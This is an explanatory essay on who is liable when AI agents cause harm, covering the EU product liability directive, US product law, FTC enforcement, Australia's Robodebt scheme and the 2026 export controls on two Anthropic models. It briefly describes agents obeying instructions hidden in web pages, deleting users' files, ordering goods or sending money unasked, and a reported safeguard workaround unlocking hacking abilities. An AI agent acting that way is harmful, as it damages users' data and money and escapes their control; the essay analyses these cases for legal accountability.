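Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, no. 2024/2853) settles the question by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. It also treats any provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as a manufacturer.

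The directive does not, however, treat information as a product, so it excludes the contents of an e-book. When an agent deletes a file, the software itself has clearly caused the damage. An agent that recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning fluids is a harder case, because the manufacturer could argue that information harmed the customer, as bad advice in a book might harm a reader.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else develop it, or puts their name on it and presents it as their own. A supermarket that sells another company's agent under its own brand is liable for it as if it had built it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component went into the product with the manufacturer's consent and made it defective. The language model inside an agent looks like such a component, so a victim could probably claim against both the company that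 sold the agent and the company that supplied the model. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into an agent it sells, the company, not the model's developers, is liable for the model's defects. Software supplied in exchange for users' personal data counts as commercial, even if it is free of charge, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

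Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Choosing from the agent's settings menu would rarely qualify, because the manufacturer foresaw those choices. Modifying a diary-keeping agent to control the gas boilers in a block of flats probably would.

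### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what other products it will work with, and whether it can keep learning. People may be entitled to more safety than they actually expect. If agents became notorious for losing files, for example, people would still be entitled to something better.

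Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A person who approves an agent's fortieth request of the day without reading it seems very similar. The Parliament and Council also say that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning cannot replace a safe design.

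Foreseeable use does not include crime, but a crime by someone else does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the manufacturer must compensate the victim in full, provided that the weakness made the agent less safe than the public could expect and the directive covers that kind of damage.

Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A preamble creates no liability by itself, but courts use it to interpret the law, and this sentence leaves manufacturers little room to argue that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. California's AB 316 excludes that defence.

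Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive keeps this defence but removes it where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates still has control. If an agent's seller arranges for its model supplier to replace the model every few months, and the latest version is more reckless than the one before, the seller is liable for the new version because it consented to the change. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but it makes a manufacturer liable when a missing one causes damage, and it lets a court reduce the compensation of a victim who negligently failed to install one.

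A manufacturer can also plead the *development risk defence* by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, not just that it was unaware of the defect itself. The defence would be weak against a claim about hidden instructions on web pages, which security researchers have described publicly for years, and stronger for a kind of failure nobody had seen before. Even then, the manufacturer might lose the defence later, because the European Parliament and Council extend the relevant period for as long as the product remains in the manufacturer's control.

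### How a victim can prove it

Most of the evidence about an agent's behaviour is on its manufacturer's servers. Under the directive, a victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court may also require the manufacturer to write new documents, such as a readable summary of thousands of log entries, but it must protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate.

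The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred (including a legal requirement to keep logs), or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Sometimes a victim has all the records and still can't explain what went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim shows that it was likely. This is a lower standard of proof than national courts often require. The preamble mentions machine learning and says that a victim need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions with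 its own evidence.

### Deleted photographs and unwanted boxes

Suppose a woman asks an agent to remove duplicate photographs from her laptop, and it deletes all 20,000 of her photographs, including the only ones of her late father. Removing duplicates is an ordinary use, so a court could easily find an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. A clause excluding liability in the agent's terms would have no effect against her.

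She might win very little money. If she pays a specialist €900 to recover the files, the manufacturer owes her €900. If she had a free backup, she has probably suffered no material loss. If the photographs are gone for good, compensation for grief depends on her country's law. If she is a wedding photographer and some of the pictures were for work, she cannot claim compensation for those files under the directive.

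The shop whose agent ordered 400,000 boxes is in a worse position. It is a company, and only a human being can be an injured person under the directive. Its loss is also purely financial, and the directive compensates financial loss only when it follows from injury, damaged property or destroyed data. A sole trader could qualify as an injured person but still could not recover a purely financial loss.

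| What the agent did | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deleted a consumer's private photographs | Yes, for the material loss |
| Deleted a freelance designer's client files | No, because the data were professional |
| Switched off a family's heating, so that the pipes burst | Yes, for the damage to the home |
| Sent a consumer's savings to a swindler | No, because the loss was purely financial |
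| Ordered 400,000 boxes for a shop | No, for the same reason, and because the shop is a company |
| Published an attack on a stranger | Only if it caused medically recognised harm to health |

Consumers may therefore find that nobody has to reimburse them for money an agent has lost. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an agent. Under the European directive, a customer in that position could not recover the money from the agent's manufacturer either.

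The shop could still claim that the agent did not match its description, and the advertisements would support that claim, but it might recover only €480 if the court upheld the contract's cap. It could also sue for negligence, though many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. There are decent reasons to bar businesses from claiming under strict liability, since they can insure themselves and large ones can negotiate their contracts. But a small shop cannot negotiate with a software company, and an agent that works through accounts and payments is far more likely to lose its user's money than to cause physical damage, such as a burst pipe.

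### When the new rules take effect

The directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 law continued to cover those placed on the market before that date. A product placed on the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December".

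An agent already on sale stays under the 1985 law. But the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change comes through an update or the system's continuous learning. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore move to the new law if its maker gives it the power to make payments, for example, though lawyers will no doubt dispute which updates are substantial.

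Each country also has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but that the government had still not put a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

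A directive does not bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A victim who loses because the country has not yet passed the national law may be able to claim compensation from the state instead.

National laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to prevent this. The directive lets countries exclude the development risk defence, and according to Lanphear and colleagues, Finland will do so. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the rule that helps victims who face excessive difficulties in proving their case, though the directive does not clearly permit this. A victim who can choose where to sue might do better in Finland.

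### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim had sued. It would also have let victims ask the court to presume that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care had led to the AI system's output, if that was reasonably likely. The victim would first have had to prove the breach and show that the output caused the damage. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

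The proposal would have filled some of the gaps in the product liability directive. Both companies and individuals could have relied on it, for any kind of loss that national law already compensated, including financial loss and discrimination. It would have applied to businesses that use AI as well as those that make it. If the box-maker had sued the shop for negligence, for example, the box-maker might not have had to prove exactly how the missing spending limit led to the mistaken order. But the proposal would not have created strict liability, and a victim would normally still have had to prove fault, which is often the hardest part.

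The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in a debate in October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development too. The product liability directive generally does not cover them, since a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act regulates conduct and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

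### Is software a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary from 1998, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving out that design makes the product not reasonably safe. For the agent that deleted the photographs, the alternative might be a recycle bin that keeps files for thirty days. A plaintiff can usually describe such a feature without understanding the model, so the test is easier to use against an agent than it first appears. Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

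A *failure to warn* makes a product defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If the maker of a browser agent knew about hidden instructions and did not warn customers, it would be an obvious defendant, but a customer would have to persuade a jury that a warning would have changed her behavior.

These rules apply only to products, which the Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted an encyclopaedia, picked and ate mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm used to decide which defendants to release before trial was not a product, partly because nobody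 sold it commercially.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further than either case. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied components of the system.

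The ruling only allowed Garcia's lawsuit to continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts may follow the judge's distinction but do not have to. It fits agents fairly well, because sending money or deleting files is clearly an action rather than the expression of an idea.

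American product liability, like the European directive, has a gap for financial loss. Courts generally will not use it to compensate a business that has only lost money, so the business has to rely on its contract to recover the loss.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill before the US Senate, would settle whether AI software counts as a product by declaring AI systems to be products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Like Hawley's later bill on hacking, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

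Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, for careless failure to warn and for breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. A plaintiff claiming careless design would usually have to show a reasonable alternative design. The bill does not state this requirement for the strict liability claim, so most plaintiffs would presumably prefer that claim, and courts would have to decide how far the two claims overlap. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system, so a developer could not easily deny responsibility for behavior that emerged in training.

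The bill uses "deployer" for anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including a private person. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally using the system contrary to its intended use. A deployer that was only careless would not be liable under the bill, though it might be under state law. If a deployer had neither modified nor misused the system in these ways, a court would have to release it from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party and could pay.

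If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. A shop that bought an agent from a start-up that later failed could therefore have to pay for the start-up's mistakes. This is hard on the shop, but it protects the victim and gives businesses a reason to check who they buy from. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits.

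Unlike the European directive, the US Senate bill would treat financial loss as harm. It would also make any contract term that unreasonably limited liability unenforceable, so the shop could ignore its €480 cap. But the shop might not be able to sue. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", yet it allows only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals, and classes of individuals to sue. This may be a drafting mistake. If it is deliberate, a company would have to rely on state law.

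### False claims and the Federal Trade Commission

An agent may not work as sold even if it never causes an accident. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that an accident happened or that the seller meant to deceive. To establish deception, it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.

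In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases about AI. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC challenged Workado, which had claimed that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing, only slightly better than chance.

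The case closest to agents began in August 2025, when the FTC sued Air AI. The company had sold small businesses a conversational system that would supposedly do the work of human sales staff. The FTC alleged that the software often could not do basic tasks such as placing calls, that the company failed to honour its refund guarantee, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. Consumer protection law can therefore help small businesses even where product liability law does not cover them. But they depend on the FTC to act, because private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act.

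In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving subscribers the means to produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the resulting order, reasoning that a service is not unlawful merely because somebody could misuse it. That is a sensible general rule, but it is less convincing for a feature that a company built specifically to write reviews from almost no information about the product.

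In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, but its interest in safeguards suggests that it may treat a promise of safety like any other advertising claim. If a company tells customers that it constantly monitors its agents but doesn't, the claim could be deceptive even if no agent ever hurts a customer.

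### Can an agent that does everything be defective?

Product liability law asks whether a product was safe for the uses its maker intended or should have expected. A kettle has an obvious use, but a general-purpose agent may book a holiday and edit a tax return on the same day. Its manufacturer can therefore object that the agent has no fixed intended use against which a court could judge its safety. The manufacturer might add that it cannot test an agent on every task that millions of people will invent.

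Many agent failures are dangerous whatever the task. Whether it is planning a wedding or running a warehouse, an agent should not permanently delete files without asking, obey a stranger's hidden instructions, or pay an unfamiliar account without confirmation. A court can judge how the agent handles irreversible steps without deciding what the agent is for, just as it can judge a laptop's battery without asking what the owner writes on it. The American test for design defects helps here because it compares the agent with a safer design of the same product.

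Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, as under the AI Act, a manufacturer's marketing would help determine an agent's intended use. If the purpose were unstated, a court would infer it from the target market and how the agent was distributed. Advertising an agent for everything would increase the manufacturer's liability, because a use the manufacturer intended could not count as a deployer's misuse. A manufacturer that finds this too risky can sell its agent for fewer purposes and build it to decline the others.

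The objection is stronger when an agent performs a specialised task badly. Suppose a parent asks an office agent to work out a child's dose of medicine and order it, and the agent gets the dose wrong. A manufacturer can foresee such requests, but it is unclear whether parents are entitled to the accuracy of a pharmacist or only that of a careful amateur. Requiring the agent to refuse every medical request would avoid the problem but leave families who have nobody else to ask without help. A fairer standard would depend on what the manufacturer claimed and what it knew. If its own tests had shown that the agent got one dose in twenty wrong, the manufacturer should at least have stopped the agent from placing the order.

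## How can regulators misuse agents or their power over them, and who checks them?

A benefit claimant cannot switch to a different welfare department the way a shop can replace a purchasing agent it dislikes. Governments can also order a company to withdraw an agent, or the model inside it, from everyone who uses it. People usually cannot avoid the harm when a government makes a mistake, and they often find it harder to win compensation from a government than from a company.

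Public bodies can do wrong in three ways. They can use automation against people without adequate checks, like the agency in the earlier example that fined a box-maker forty times for goods that had arrived on time. They can use their power over agents for an improper purpose, or for one they refuse to explain. And they can fail to act when they should, or act in the interest of the companies they supervise.

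### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, is the best-documented case of careless government automation. Its software was not an AI agent, because it did a fixed calculation and chose none of its own steps. The case is still a useful precedent because officials removed people from a decision and let the computer's answer stand, and an agency could just as easily do that with an agent.

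Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those who earn more in a fortnight usually receive less benefit. The tax office generally has only a person's earnings for the whole year. Robodebt's software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job, went on benefits and honestly reported no income from January to June. Averaging gives her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income.

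The department then asked her to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or could not find her old payslips, the department could treat the average as fact and demand repayment. Staff had previously done much of this checking themselves, often by asking employers for records. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme pursued overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

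Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the government's count of victims as more than 500,000. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

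The Robodebt scheme lasted more than four years even though tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The department did not appeal those rulings, so no higher court considered the method, and officials kept using it on other people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. The next year it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, mostly by refunding money and cancelling debts.

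A Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the legal blog barnoldlaw, records that the Commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, which were supposed to protect the public. The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme in 2017 without challenging its legality, after officials set out to mislead his staff.

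In a sealed chapter of its report, the Commission recommended that the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and several other bodies investigate individuals. The government has since released the chapter, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations are complete. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, two of them former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all. It could fine, reprimand or demote those still working for the government but could not punish those who had left.

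### How public bodies use agents now

Most of the government AI agents that officials have described do office work. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, gave all its employees the option to use agents for tasks that include reviewing applications, planning inspections and managing meetings. In January 2026 the British government announced that Anthropic would help it build an agent to guide job-seekers through public services.

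The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that eleven agencies' uses of generative AI had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In January 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify and track the risks of the chatbots its clinicians were using. That warning applies even more to agents, which can also take actions. Neither audit measured how often the software made mistakes in people's cases, which is what a person facing a penalty would most want to know.

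The FDA's agents assist people who still make the decisions. Human decision-making protects the public only if those people have time to check the agents' work and disagree with it. An inspector who must approve a hundred draft findings in a morning has too little time to do so, like the employee described earlier who had 600 orders to approve in a day.

An agent could also make unlawful decisions that are harder to stop than Robodebt's. Robodebt's software made the same mistake in every case, so lawyers in Australia could challenge the whole scheme by challenging one woman's debt. An agent's mistakes might vary, such as misreading a payslip in one case and confusing two people with the same name in the next. The agency could then admit and correct each error while insisting that there was nothing wrong with the system.

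### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. These controls let a government forbid the supply of sensitive goods or technology to foreigners without a licence. Because most agents run on a few companies' models, an official who can stop a model can also stop agents that other companies build on it.

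Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Three days later, it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it could not sort customers by nationality at short notice.

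The government said it was preventing a security threat. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had found a way round the safeguards, that Anthropic had declined to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* identified the company as Amazon and reported that it and five others had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

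Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model with a flaw of this kind would halt almost all new releases. Accounts of the phone calls also differ. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns, while a source close to the company said officials had given no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

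A government does not have to wait for a catastrophe to act, and agents' hacking abilities were a real danger in 2026, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed a month later. But the letter did not specify the danger. A senior official also complained to Fox Business about Anthropic's "recklessness", which was partly a complaint about its attitude. The company's attitude would matter if it had refused to fix a dangerous fault, but an official's loss of patience is not a good reason to stop the company's customers from working.

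The letter's legal basis was also unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows officials to tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. According to Mayer Brown, a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent.

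On 26 June a second letter allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added filters to block more hacking tasks, and that some routine coding requests would temporarily go to an older model. It was not clear which change had satisfied the officials, so another company trying to avoid the same treatment would have had to guess what to change.

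### Voluntary testing under secret rules

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a supposedly voluntary programme for testing advanced models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Under the text in the Federal Register, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios, David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, secured that disclaimer because he feared that licensing would benefit the biggest companies.

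Critics on both left and right think the government created a licensing system anyway. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order really set up involuntary approval. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, made the argument at length. It points out that two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration had reportedly approved.

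Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, supported this reading in testimony to a House committee in July. Asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models (S&P Global, 2026). The programme is hardly voluntary if companies that stay out can expect a letter like Anthropic's.

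Licensing is not wrong in itself, since governments license medicines and aircraft. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects to a president controlling releases without clear authority from Congress and without published rules. He argues that officials could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. He does not show that either has happened, but nobody outside the government could easily find out if it had.

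The administration finished the testing framework around the start of August and did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had been able to read the rules, while the government had largely left out developers of open-source models.

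*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the White House's cyber office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office cited exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and privileged internal discussions.

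There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a list of the hacking techniques that testers look for would help hackers. The same reasoning does not obviously apply to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for appealing a decision, and a court could order the government to release those parts separately if the exemptions do not cover them. It also seems odd to call a document an internal discussion if the companies it governs have read it.

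### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

Suspicion about the June letter was stronger because Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. It had signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company wanted assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after negotiations failed, the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a company's products out of defence work.

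The department had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge concluded that the department had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the department keep removing the company's models and bar contractors from using them in the department's work. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects in *D.C.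 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

The department has a serious argument that voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but not the directors of a software company, and that an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker might disable it in a crisis. However, the department could have met that concern by buying a different model. A designation also affects other contractors that want to use Anthropic's products, which puts pressure on the company to change its terms. Whether that pressure is legitimate depends on the department's motive, so the California ruling badly damages its case.

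Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some observers saw the June letter as part of the same campaign. That remains speculation. The letter came from a different department, which gave a different reason and withdrew the controls within three weeks. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by stating publicly what threat it had in mind and what steps would resolve it.

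### Regulatory capture and Anthropic's draft bill

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation, because a few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each lose a little. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic policy historian David Moss later proposed a stricter test, under which critics must show what the public interest required, that policy repeatedly moved away from it, and that the industry intended and brought about the change. Under this test, a regulator's lack of staff or a bad decision is a failure but isn't enough to show capture.

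In October 2026 critics made the charge against a bill Anthropic had drafted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, relying on Politico's reporting, says the bill would let the government block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would assess each lab periodically. The lab could pay the evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. Anthropic says these are sensible policies it has openly advocated since June.

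High thresholds benefit a company that has just had two products withdrawn. If a purchasing agent cost each of 10,000 small shops $50,000, the total loss would be $500 million, and the government could not use this power to block the model. The limit is also defensible, because a power to halt a product that hundreds of millions of people use should probably be reserved for grave dangers, and courts and consumer agencies can deal with smaller losses. The bill is therefore more worrying if it removes those remedies.

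A rival draft in the Senate shows how that could happen. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws. The senators have not published a text, so it is unclear whether it would affect cases like California's lawsuit over Hugging Face. If it did, people could lose the protection of state law and be left with a federal law that deals only with catastrophes.

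Anthropic's proposal is weaker on how evaluators are paid. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this kind of arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A rule that payment must not affect an evaluator's independence does little unless someone other than the laboratory chooses and pays the evaluator.

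By Carpenter and Moss's test, the bill is not evidence of capture. It shows that Anthropic wants a particular law, but Congress has not passed it and no regulator has changed its policy as a result. The June letter also suggests that the government was willing to hurt Anthropic. Sacks, by contrast, worries about capture because he thinks strict licensing would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. Both arguments can be right about different rules. Sacks's worry may apply better to the secret framework than to the draft bill, since large developers already know what the framework requires and many of their competitors do not.

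Inaction can have simpler causes. In comments that PYMNTS repeated, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government was improvising in June 2026 because it had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts it needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

### Who can overrule a regulator

Courts can declare a public body's decision unlawful through *judicial review*. A judge asks whether the body had the legal power it used, followed a fair procedure and had a rational basis for its decision, but does not usually decide which policy would have been best. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, but the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from that Act. A company that receives a letter like Anthropic's must instead argue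 that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and both are harder to prove than poor reasoning.

Legislatures can question officials, cut their budgets and change the law. At the July hearing, Kessler admitted that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and he said the law did not require them to. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. The members couldn't make Kessler publish the evaluation at the hearing.

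Auditors such as the GAO examine how agencies spend money and whether programmes work. Inspectors general do similar work from inside an agency and can also investigate misconduct. They are independent in principle, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed at least seventeen of them. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general.

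An ombudsman investigates complaints from the public, usually for free, and recommends a remedy. This may be the most practical route for the box-maker with forty wrongful fines, because a lawsuit could cost more than the fines. But ombudsmen depend on honest answers from officials, which Australia's ombudsman did not get in 2017.

### Why victims seldom get compensation

A court that cancels an unlawful decision does not automatically make the government pay for the damage. Since 1946 Americans have been able to sue the federal government when its employees are negligent, but the law has a *discretionary function exception*, which the Supreme Court explained in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). The government is immune if the employee had a real choice, of a kind that involves public policy. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine, could proceed with his claim because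 he alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules gave them no choice but to obtain.

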